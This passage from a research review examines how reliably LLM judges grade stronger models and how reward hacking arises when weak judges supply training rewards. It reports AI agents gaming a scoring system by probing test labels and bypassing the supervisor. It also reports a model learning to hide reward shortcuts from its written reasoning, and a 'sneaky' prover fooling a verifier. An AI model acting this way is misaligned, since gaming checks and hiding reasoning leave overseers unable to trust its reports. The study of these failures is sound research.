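When the 4B candidate could reason, it answered 84% of questions correctly, and after training, the judge's acceptance rate was only about nine points above the candidate's accuracy. The judge had fewer mistakes to accept, but it still accepted 54% of them.

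Zhou also tried a harder task, with 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked one it accepted. The table shows how much more often the judges accepted the chosen programs than those programs passed hidden tests.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Committing to a solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 38 points | 23 points |

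Committing to its own answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its answers were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but a 14B judge that committed first did no better than the 8B one. In these results, the judges were at least as large as the model they graded. The wording of the prompt had an even bigger effect on some models. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate was 11 points below the true pass rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

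Chen and colleagues studied agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions, with a judge deciding whether to keep each new version. On research-level mathematics, they found that judges could not tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance. They first screened the judges by whether they could solve such problems more often than guessing would. Judges that failed the screen let through changes that made the agent worse. One that passed let through no harmful changes, but it rejected some real improvements. They also warn that a judge's published benchmark score can overstate its ability, partly because the judge may have seen the questions in training.

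A developer can recover some of the wrongly rejected answers by treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely instead of as a rejection, as MirageCheck does with medical images. In the example with the stronger candidate, this would send 400 answers, 320 of them correct, to a second check. But the judge got 380 of those 400 problems wrong, so the second check can't just be the judge trying to solve them again.

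## Checking long chains of thought

A judge that can't solve a problem could still check the candidate model's reasoning trace for errors. The trace shows assumptions and calculations that the answer alone leaves out. But it is also a long argument for one answer, written by a model that may be more capable than the judge.

### Judging with and without the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3 8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% of them right. Ten judges then graded each answer twice, once without the model's reasoning trace and once with it. They had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. The table shows six of the judges, and each cell gives the rate without the trace, then with it.

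| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84% / 96% | 50% / 86% | 67% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% / 94% | 58% / 74% | 68% / 60% |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 75% / 85% | 19% / 57% | 78% / 64% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 83% | 30% / 29% | 79% / 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% / 75% | 45% / 23% | 73% / 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 56% | 29% / 8% | 81% / 74% |

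The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers when they saw the trace. The stronger judges became stricter, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the trace as evidence. Claude's plain accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that rejected more answers would have gained accuracy. Claude also rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Of these six judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved in balanced accuracy.

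On GSM8K, plain accuracy was misleading in the other direction. Qwen3 8B had answered 94% of the questions correctly, so as a judge it could score well by accepting nearly every answer, which it did when it saw the traces. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning traces made every judge more lenient, including the strong ones. Judges similarly missed more of the tidy, consistent errors that strong models make.

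Judges also reacted to how a trace reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of Earth's orbit, into traces. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

Newer judges can be misled too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges by showing them explanations rather than full traces. A plausible explanation made them, on average, about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer, and a deliberately persuasive one had no greater effect. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

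A model that reads another model's reasoning trace can reach the same answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that models given another model's complete trace came within half a percentage point of that model's accuracy on competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, and within four points on logic puzzles. Following the trace helps a weak model when the trace is right. The averages don't show how often models followed wrong traces, but a judge that always reached the same answer as the trace would accept every wrong answer.

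### Answers, first errors and scores for every step

A judge can use a trace to grade the final answer, to find the first wrong step, or to grade every step. The right result can be different for each task, as in this made-up trace:

| Step | Text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 24 = 398 | No |
| 2 | To check, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 | Yes |
| 3 | 340 + 68 = 408, so 398 was wrong | Yes |
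| 4 | The answer is 408 | Yes |

A judge that grades the final answer should accept this trace, while a judge that looks for the first error should name step 1. A process reward model, which gives every step a numerical score, should score step 1 low and the others high. In practice, it may score every step low. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that such models typically learn from data that labels every step after an error as wrong, so they can miss a recovery. This is more likely to happen in longer traces because the candidate has more chances to recover.

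*ProcessBench*, a common test of whether a judge can find the first error in a solution, includes flawed and correct solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on the two groups (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). A judge that finds 60% of first errors and recognizes 90% of correct solutions scores $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 72\%$. A judge that calls every solution correct scores zero because its accuracy on the flawed solutions is zero.

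Finding the first error is usually harder than grading individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which uses records of agents using tools, Gemini 3 Flash graded 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. One reason, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), is that a mistake may look plausible until its consequences appear, so a judge that reads in order can mark a later step as the first error.

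Long traces also contain abandoned attempts and repetition. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how these affect the answer, using Qwen3 8B's traces on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks. Their system arranges each trace as a tree, attaching every step to the earlier result it depends on. Exact solvers then check whether each step follows from that result and whether the model could still reach a solution from there.

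Most of the clutter did little harm. Traces in which the model derived a result again had about the same odds of ending in a wrong answer as other traces of the same length on the same task (an odds ratio of 0.98). Abandoning an attempt that could have succeeded also made little difference (1.07), because the model usually found the answer another way. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high if a step didn't follow from earlier results, and ten times as high if the model committed to an answer that contradicted its own results or the task.

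A judge therefore has to find the few harmful steps among many harmless ones, and often has to use text from much earlier to do so. In one puzzle, step 90 contradicted an assumption from step 66. A process reward model missed this and flagged step 112, where Qwen correctly dropped the assumption. Human reviewers confirmed only 9% of the steps the reward model flagged as unsupported, compared with 78% of those ARBOR flagged. The reward model was built for mathematics, though, and ARBOR relies on solvers that exist only for tasks with exact rules.

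### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests judges on real reasoning traces. It contains 1,236 traces that QwQ 32B Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens.

GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, each covering one subtask. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked whether each section was useful and whether it contained an error. For each error, they noted where it began, explained it and wrote a correction. They judged 27% of the sections redundant and found that about two thirds of the models' attempts to reconsider their work achieved nothing. Automatic checks had selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so these figures may not apply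 to traces in general.

Ordinary language models, which the researchers call critics, had to list every wrong section. For process reward models, the researchers counted a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. For each trace, they calculated the two rates in the table and F1, which combines them, then averaged the results.

| Judge | Type | Wrong sections found | Flagged sections that were wrong | F1 |
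|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Critic | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Critic | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic, reasoning | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | Critic, reasoning | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
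| Skywork-o1-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Even the best judge missed more than 40% of the wrong sections, and most of the sections it flagged were correct. Models trained for long reasoning were no better as critics than other models, and the larger Qwen reward model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

The rule for flagging sections probably explains some of the reward models' poor results. The section that Skywork's model scored lowest in each trace was wrong 31.6% of the time, even though the model's F1 was only 2.2%. The smaller Qwen model's lowest-scored section was wrong 49.2% of the time.

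Critics did notably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of reward models varied less with length because they judged one section at a time, but they scored lower overall. Longer traces may also come from harder problems, so length may not be the only cause.

All three models that wrote the traces were worse at finding errors in their own traces than in the others'. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower on its own traces. This fits the view that a judge's independence from the model it grades matters, but DeepSeek-R1's traces may also have been harder for any judge. Calculation errors were the easiest for most critics to recognize, and they made up only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors, compared with 17.9% of QwQ's.

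### Newer judges on the same traces

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of DeltaBench. It scored 43.4% on the original measure, barely above GPT-4 Turbo's 40.8% a year earlier, although the two studies used different prompts.

The main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that a judge flags and the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. Opus 4.6 scored 58.4% on DeltaBench and 73.7% on the finished olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*. A messy chain of thought may be harder to check than a finished proof, though DeltaBench also covers more subjects.

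Three runs of the much cheaper gpt-oss-120B, working together, did better than Opus 4.6 on both benchmarks. Each run listed the errors it found, and then the three discussed them. On DeltaBench they reached 61.5%, compared with 53.3% to 55.7% for the individual runs. On the proofs they reached 82.3%, close to GPT-5.4's 83.9%, and cost about $12, compared with $79 for Opus 4.6.

Each of the three runs of the same model found errors that the others missed, even though such copies usually make a poor panel. Combining their three lists of errors gave most of the benefit. A majority vote on each step did much worse, because the runs seldom flagged exactly the same steps.

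The study also shows how often a trace can contain errors and still end in the right answer. Nvidia's nemotron-3-super wrote 1,920 traces for the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME competition, and 1,536 of them had the right answer. A jury of four other open models looked for errors:

| | Jury found no error | Jury found an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1,031 | 505 | 1,536 |
| Wrong answer | 12 | 372 | 384 |

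A judge that rejected every trace with a reported error would catch 97% of the wrong answers but accept only 67% of the right ones. Nobody checked the reported errors, so some of the 505 may be false alarms and others may be real mistakes that didn't affect the answer. The jurors were large, recent models, so the result is weak evidence about judges that can't solve the problems.

### Records of research agents

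A research agent searches the web, reads sources and writes a report. Its record includes its reasoning, tool calls and their results, but no final answer that can be checked against a key. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on such records after a language model had edited one step or passage to contain a specific fault, such as a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Two reviewers confirmed that the edited version had the fault and the original didn't.

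The judge scored both versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best judge on reasoning faults, gpt-oss-120B, succeeded on 45.7% of them. GPT-5.3 Codex was the best on tool-use faults, at 54.5%, and on report faults, at 47.5%. The judges therefore often gave a damaged record a score at least as high as the original's. Because ties counted as failures, success rates near 50% don't mean that the judges were guessing.

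Judging individual steps instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's success on reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. A small edit may not change the score of a long record, so part of this gain may come from fewer ties. Judging the whole record worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting from the user's question.

### Whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's trace

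A weaker judge can check a trace only if it can follow it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured this by having a weak model finish a stronger model's work. They took a trace with a correct answer, cut it off at various points, and recorded whether the weak model reached the right answer from there. If $\mu(x)$ is the weak model's accuracy after seeing the first $x$ percent of the steps and $X$ is the set of cutoff points, then

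$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

If a weak model is right 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the time after each successive quarter of a trace, the transfer utility is the average, 55%. If its accuracy stays at 20% for the first three quarters and jumps to 90% after the last, the transfer utility is 37.5%, because most of the trace didn't help.

The researchers collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic questions. Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B were the weak models. The table shows eight of the 12 models. A length rank of 1 means the shortest traces.

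| Model | Solving accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ 32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Across the 12 models, ranks for accuracy and overall transfer utility have a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Kimi-K2 is third in accuracy but first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 is third in transfer utility. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest, and report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Trace length has a clearer relationship with transfer utility (0.68), and longer traces generally help weak models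 more.

Traces from models with higher transfer utility were also easier to check, at least in mathematics. Phi-3-Mini read complete traces and flagged those it judged incorrect. The share of flagged traces that were really wrong correlated with the transfer utility of the model that wrote them, at 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural errors. Phi-3-Mini's F1 on natural errors was 0.80 for Kimi-K2's traces but only 0.47 for gpt-oss-120B's, although the models' errors came from different sets of problems.

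On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a clear trace doesn't help a judge that lacks the facts to check it, much like the judges that lacked knowledge of an accounting rule.

In an earlier paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tried to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. Over repeated rounds of training on grade-school math problems, a small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but that prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone.

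### Whether the trace shows what the model did

Even a readable trace may leave out work that affected the answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the traces of Qwen3 4B and three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. One trace contained the error 3 + 4 = 6 and reached an answer of $20. After the trace, the model gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the error.

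On grade-school problems, the DeepSeek models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B recovered silently in 20.1% and corrected the error openly in 42.7%. Silent recovery also occurred on new, unpublished problems, so the models hadn't simply memorized the answers. It also occurred when the researchers hid the original question, so the models weren't just ignoring the trace and solving the problem again.

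A judge that read such a trace would have good reason to reject a correct answer. But when no errors were inserted, a wrong conclusion in the trace preceded a correct answer in at most 1.9% of cases.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalized a model for shortcuts it discussed in its written reasoning. The shortcuts were ways to earn reward without properly doing the task. The run was not part of training Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model.

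Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A judge that relied on the model's admissions would have found slightly fewer shortcuts, even though they had become more common.

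Many judges can't read the original traces. Roytburg and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, warns that future models might reason in internal states instead of text, which would leave no trace to check. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace today's.

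## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's verdicts

A judge's errors matter more when its verdicts serve as rewards, because each training step makes the model more likely to produce answers like those the judge accepted. If the judge tends to accept a certain type of wrong answer, that type can become common even if it was rare at first.

Suppose 60% of a candidate's answers are correct, 36% contain ordinary mistakes and 4% contain convincing ones. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 30% of those with ordinary mistakes and 95% of those with convincing ones. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks every round in proportion to its acceptance rate.

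| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Convincing mistakes | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 63% |
| 3 | 87% | 3% | 10% | 80% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 84% |
| 20 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 90% |

Training improves accuracy for three rounds by removing ordinary mistakes. After that, most of the remaining wrong answers are convincing ones, which the judge accepts more often than correct answers, so further training lowers accuracy. Researchers call this reward hacking. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer without an answer key would see no sign of the problem.

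### Random errors and repeated errors

Errors that don't favor any particular kind of answer do much less harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to each problem and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As before, $p$ is the candidate's accuracy, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct answers, $f$ of wrong ones and $m$ of all answers. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, accuracy changes over time as

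$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{a-f}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The sign of $a - f$ decides whether accuracy rises or falls, because nothing else in the formula can be negative. A judge that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would eventually train the model to perfect accuracy, but slowly. Because of the factor $p^2$, a model that never solves a problem can't learn to solve it this way. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to program. The model's accuracy rose when $a - f$ was positive and fell when $a - f$ was negative.

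This result doesn't protect against the pattern in the table, where $a - f$ starts at about 43 percentage points but drops just below zero by the third round, because training changes which wrong answers the judge sees.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested both random errors and the errors of model judges. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed all the test results for some groups of programs. Reversing 20% of the groups leaves 60% of the learning signal on average, because the reversed groups cancel another 20%. With 20% reversed, the model's score late in training was within one point of the 89.0% it reached without errors. With 30% reversed, it was two points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The margins of error were wider than one point, so small losses are uncertain.

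They then replaced the tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The model started at 48.7% and peaked at 90.0% with the real tests, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which was half the model's size. The smaller judge produced only about half the improvement that the real tests did. Each result with a judge comes from a single run, and the judges may have differed in how many errors they made as well as in which ones.

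But repeated errors don't always spread. In Zhang's programming study, the incomplete tests still accepted right programs more often than wrong ones on average. Wrong programs that passed the tests persisted through training but did not become more common.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The idea that a model could learn more than its supervisor knows became a research program in 2023, when Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. They first trained a small supervisor on true labels and had it label new examples. A larger student then learned from those labels, and a copy of the student learned from the true labels to show what it could have achieved. They called the student's improvement over its supervisor weak-to-strong generalization and measured it as

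$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on true labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
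| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the closest to judging, because the student is learning to be a judge itself, and it had the worst results.

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on because it has already learned much of the task. Suppose a weak supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets most sarcastic ones wrong. The labels still mostly follow a distinction that a large student learned before this training. To copy the errors too, the student would have to learn an extra rule about which reviews the supervisor mislabels, and with limited training it may not. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did.

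With enough training, the student would learn the supervisor's errors too. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. One remedy was to also reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the supervisor and student were closer, it helped little or did harm.

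*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student model outperforms its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that copied its teacher exactly would never disagree with it and would gain nothing. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students improve more when they are less similar to their teachers.

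But Burns and colleagues trained these students on a fixed set of labels. They did not study reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing new answers for the judge to grade and so can find judging errors that never appeared in any fixed set.

### Learning from a weaker model's reasoning

A weak model can also supply examples for a stronger model to imitate, instead of verdicts. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen2.5 models write reasoning traces for mathematics problems and trained larger Qwen2.5 models to imitate them. They measured the gap recovered as Burns and colleagues had, but the ceiling was the larger model's performance after reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on a standard mathematics test for a 7-billion-parameter student whose 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.0%.

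| Training of the student | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | – |
| Traces with wrong answers only | 70.2% | 53% |
| All traces | 71.2% | 58% |
| Traces with right answers only | 79.0% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 94% depends on an answer key, which the researchers used to discard traces with wrong answers. That key would not exist for problems too hard for people to check. Without the key, the student recovered 58%, which is still a large improvement for a student whose teacher was slightly worse than itself.

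Even traces with wrong answers helped, probably because the student lacked a way of working through problems more than mathematical knowledge. In one example, the student's solution grew from 307 tokens before training to 984 afterward, keeping the teacher's structure but correcting the teacher's calculation. The teacher's training mattered more than its size. The student reached 71.2% with traces from the 1.5B teacher, which had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but only 67.2% with traces from a 32B model without that training.

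This also means the weak teachers had already benefited from checked answers during their own training, so some of that information reached the students indirectly. A student can also have a positive recovery score even if its accuracy fell. With a 0.5B teacher and unfiltered traces, the same student dropped from 60.2% to 52.0%, but its recovery score was still 41% because the teacher scored only 32.2%.

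### AI agents working on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that AI agents had found much better ways to learn from weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

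Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results through a forum. Their work cost about $18,000 in total, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

Many of the agents' methods used the student's existing knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One method, which recovered 78%, estimated how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples. It combined these estimates with the untrained student's preferences to produce corrected labels, trained the student on them, and repeated the process with the improved student. Another kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar texts.

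The methods didn't work equally well elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added half a point, within the margin of error. They suspect they drew out Sonnet's own preferences poorly, because they had it choose between the replies with a single token.

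The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores were based on true labels. Some agents worked out the labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. In the coding task, some got the right answers by running the programs instead of using the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but repeatedly selecting methods on the same test can also favor those that suit it by chance. The 97% is therefore less informative than the results on new tasks. The agents also had a reliable score to improve, which people would lack when overseeing a model far more capable than themselves.

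### The capability gap or the judge

When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, a weak judge may fail because the candidate is more capable than it is, or because it grades poorly whatever the candidate's ability. If the capability gap matters most, a judge that works today will need replacing as candidates improve, but if the judge's own quality matters most, a good one could last longer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take the view that reward hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it.

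With the judge's verdicts as rewards, the candidate's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. The peak was about six points above the judge's own accuracy, which is 56% of the way from the judge's accuracy to the answer-key result, by the measure used for weak-to-strong generalization. Accuracy then fell while rewards kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one.

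The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and reward hacking began sooner. But this both made the judge worse and widened the gap, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, from October 2026, tries to separate them with a crossed design, in which different judges train the same candidate and the same judge trains different candidates. The candidates were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K. The eight judges, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, answered yes or no without reasoning or a reference answer. The study covered 12 combinations of judge and candidate.

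Judge quality here is the chance that, before training, the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The plateau is how far false acceptance, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, had moved from its starting level toward 100% by steps 101 to 150, as a fraction of that distance. For example, if false acceptance rises from 20% to 60%, the plateau is 0.5. The table shows results for the smaller candidate, which started at 33% accuracy on new problems.

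| Judge | Judge quality | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% / 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% / 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% / 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% / 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% / 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% / 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% / 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

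Every judge in the table accepted more answers after training, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. In all 12 combinations, the average gain in accuracy did not exceed four points at any stage. Chenyu Zhou's training experiment, also on GSM8K, had the same result.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training was too short or badly tuned, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger candidate gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges' rewards. Its collapse can be, because its accuracy was still about 32% after the same amount of training with the answer key.

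Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 24 points for the smaller candidate, but this was misleading. In the four cases checked, it rose mostly because the candidate's varied attempts converged on the answer it was already most likely to give. Accuracy hardly improved when the candidate always picked the most likely next token.

### Why the experiment doesn't settle the dispute

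The plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality, so better judges tended to end up accepting fewer of the new wrong answers. Its correlation with the capability gap (the judge's quality minus the candidate's accuracy, both in log-odds) was only −0.30, which is compatible with no relationship.

Two judge-candidate pairs chosen in advance also contradict the view that the gap between judge and candidate matters most. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B candidate (a gap of 2.40) than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B candidate (1.49), so its false acceptance rate should have risen no faster. But it moved halfway to 100% about 3.5 times sooner.

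However, 12 combinations are too few to show that judge quality is the better explanation. The margin of error for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. Each combination had only two to four training runs, and many combinations shared a judge or a candidate, so they are not independent. The two measures also overlap, because for a given candidate, the gap is the judge's quality on a different scale minus a constant. With only two candidates, the two measures rank most of the combinations similarly.

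The experiment also included almost no weak judges. Only one, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its candidate, and it solved 58.5% of the problems compared with the candidate's 61%. False acceptance rose to nearly 100% with both this judge and the larger Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, so a wider gap between judge and candidate could hardly have raised it further.

The two explanations are also hard to treat as rivals because a judge's quality depends partly on the gap. Wang measures that quality on the answers of the candidate the judge will train. Four judges graded both candidates, and all four were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading the larger candidate. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, scored 0.74 on the smaller candidate and 0.68 on the larger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found a similar decline with much larger models. A judge that scores well on today's candidate could therefore score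 badly on its successor.

The plateau also varied with the judge's size and family. Within each family, the larger judge had a lower plateau. But the plateaus of the three judges with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, so a developer choosing by size alone could easily pick the wrong judge.

### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

None of the judges in that experiment could reason before answering. Liu and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning on general requests. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120B, which they used as the gold standard. They then used these judges to provide the rewards for training three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, and had gpt-oss-120B score the trained models' answers to new requests.

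The judges without reasoning learned to reproduce the scores well but failed as sources of reward. They soon gave the candidates nearly perfect scores, while the candidates' scores from gpt-oss-120B rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When reasoning judges supplied the rewards, the scores from gpt-oss-120B kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. The next table shows how closely each of five judges agreed with gpt-oss-120B on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when that judge supplied the rewards.

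| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given gpt-oss-120B's grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on gpt-oss-120B's traces | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on gpt-oss-120B's traces | 89.3 | Rose |

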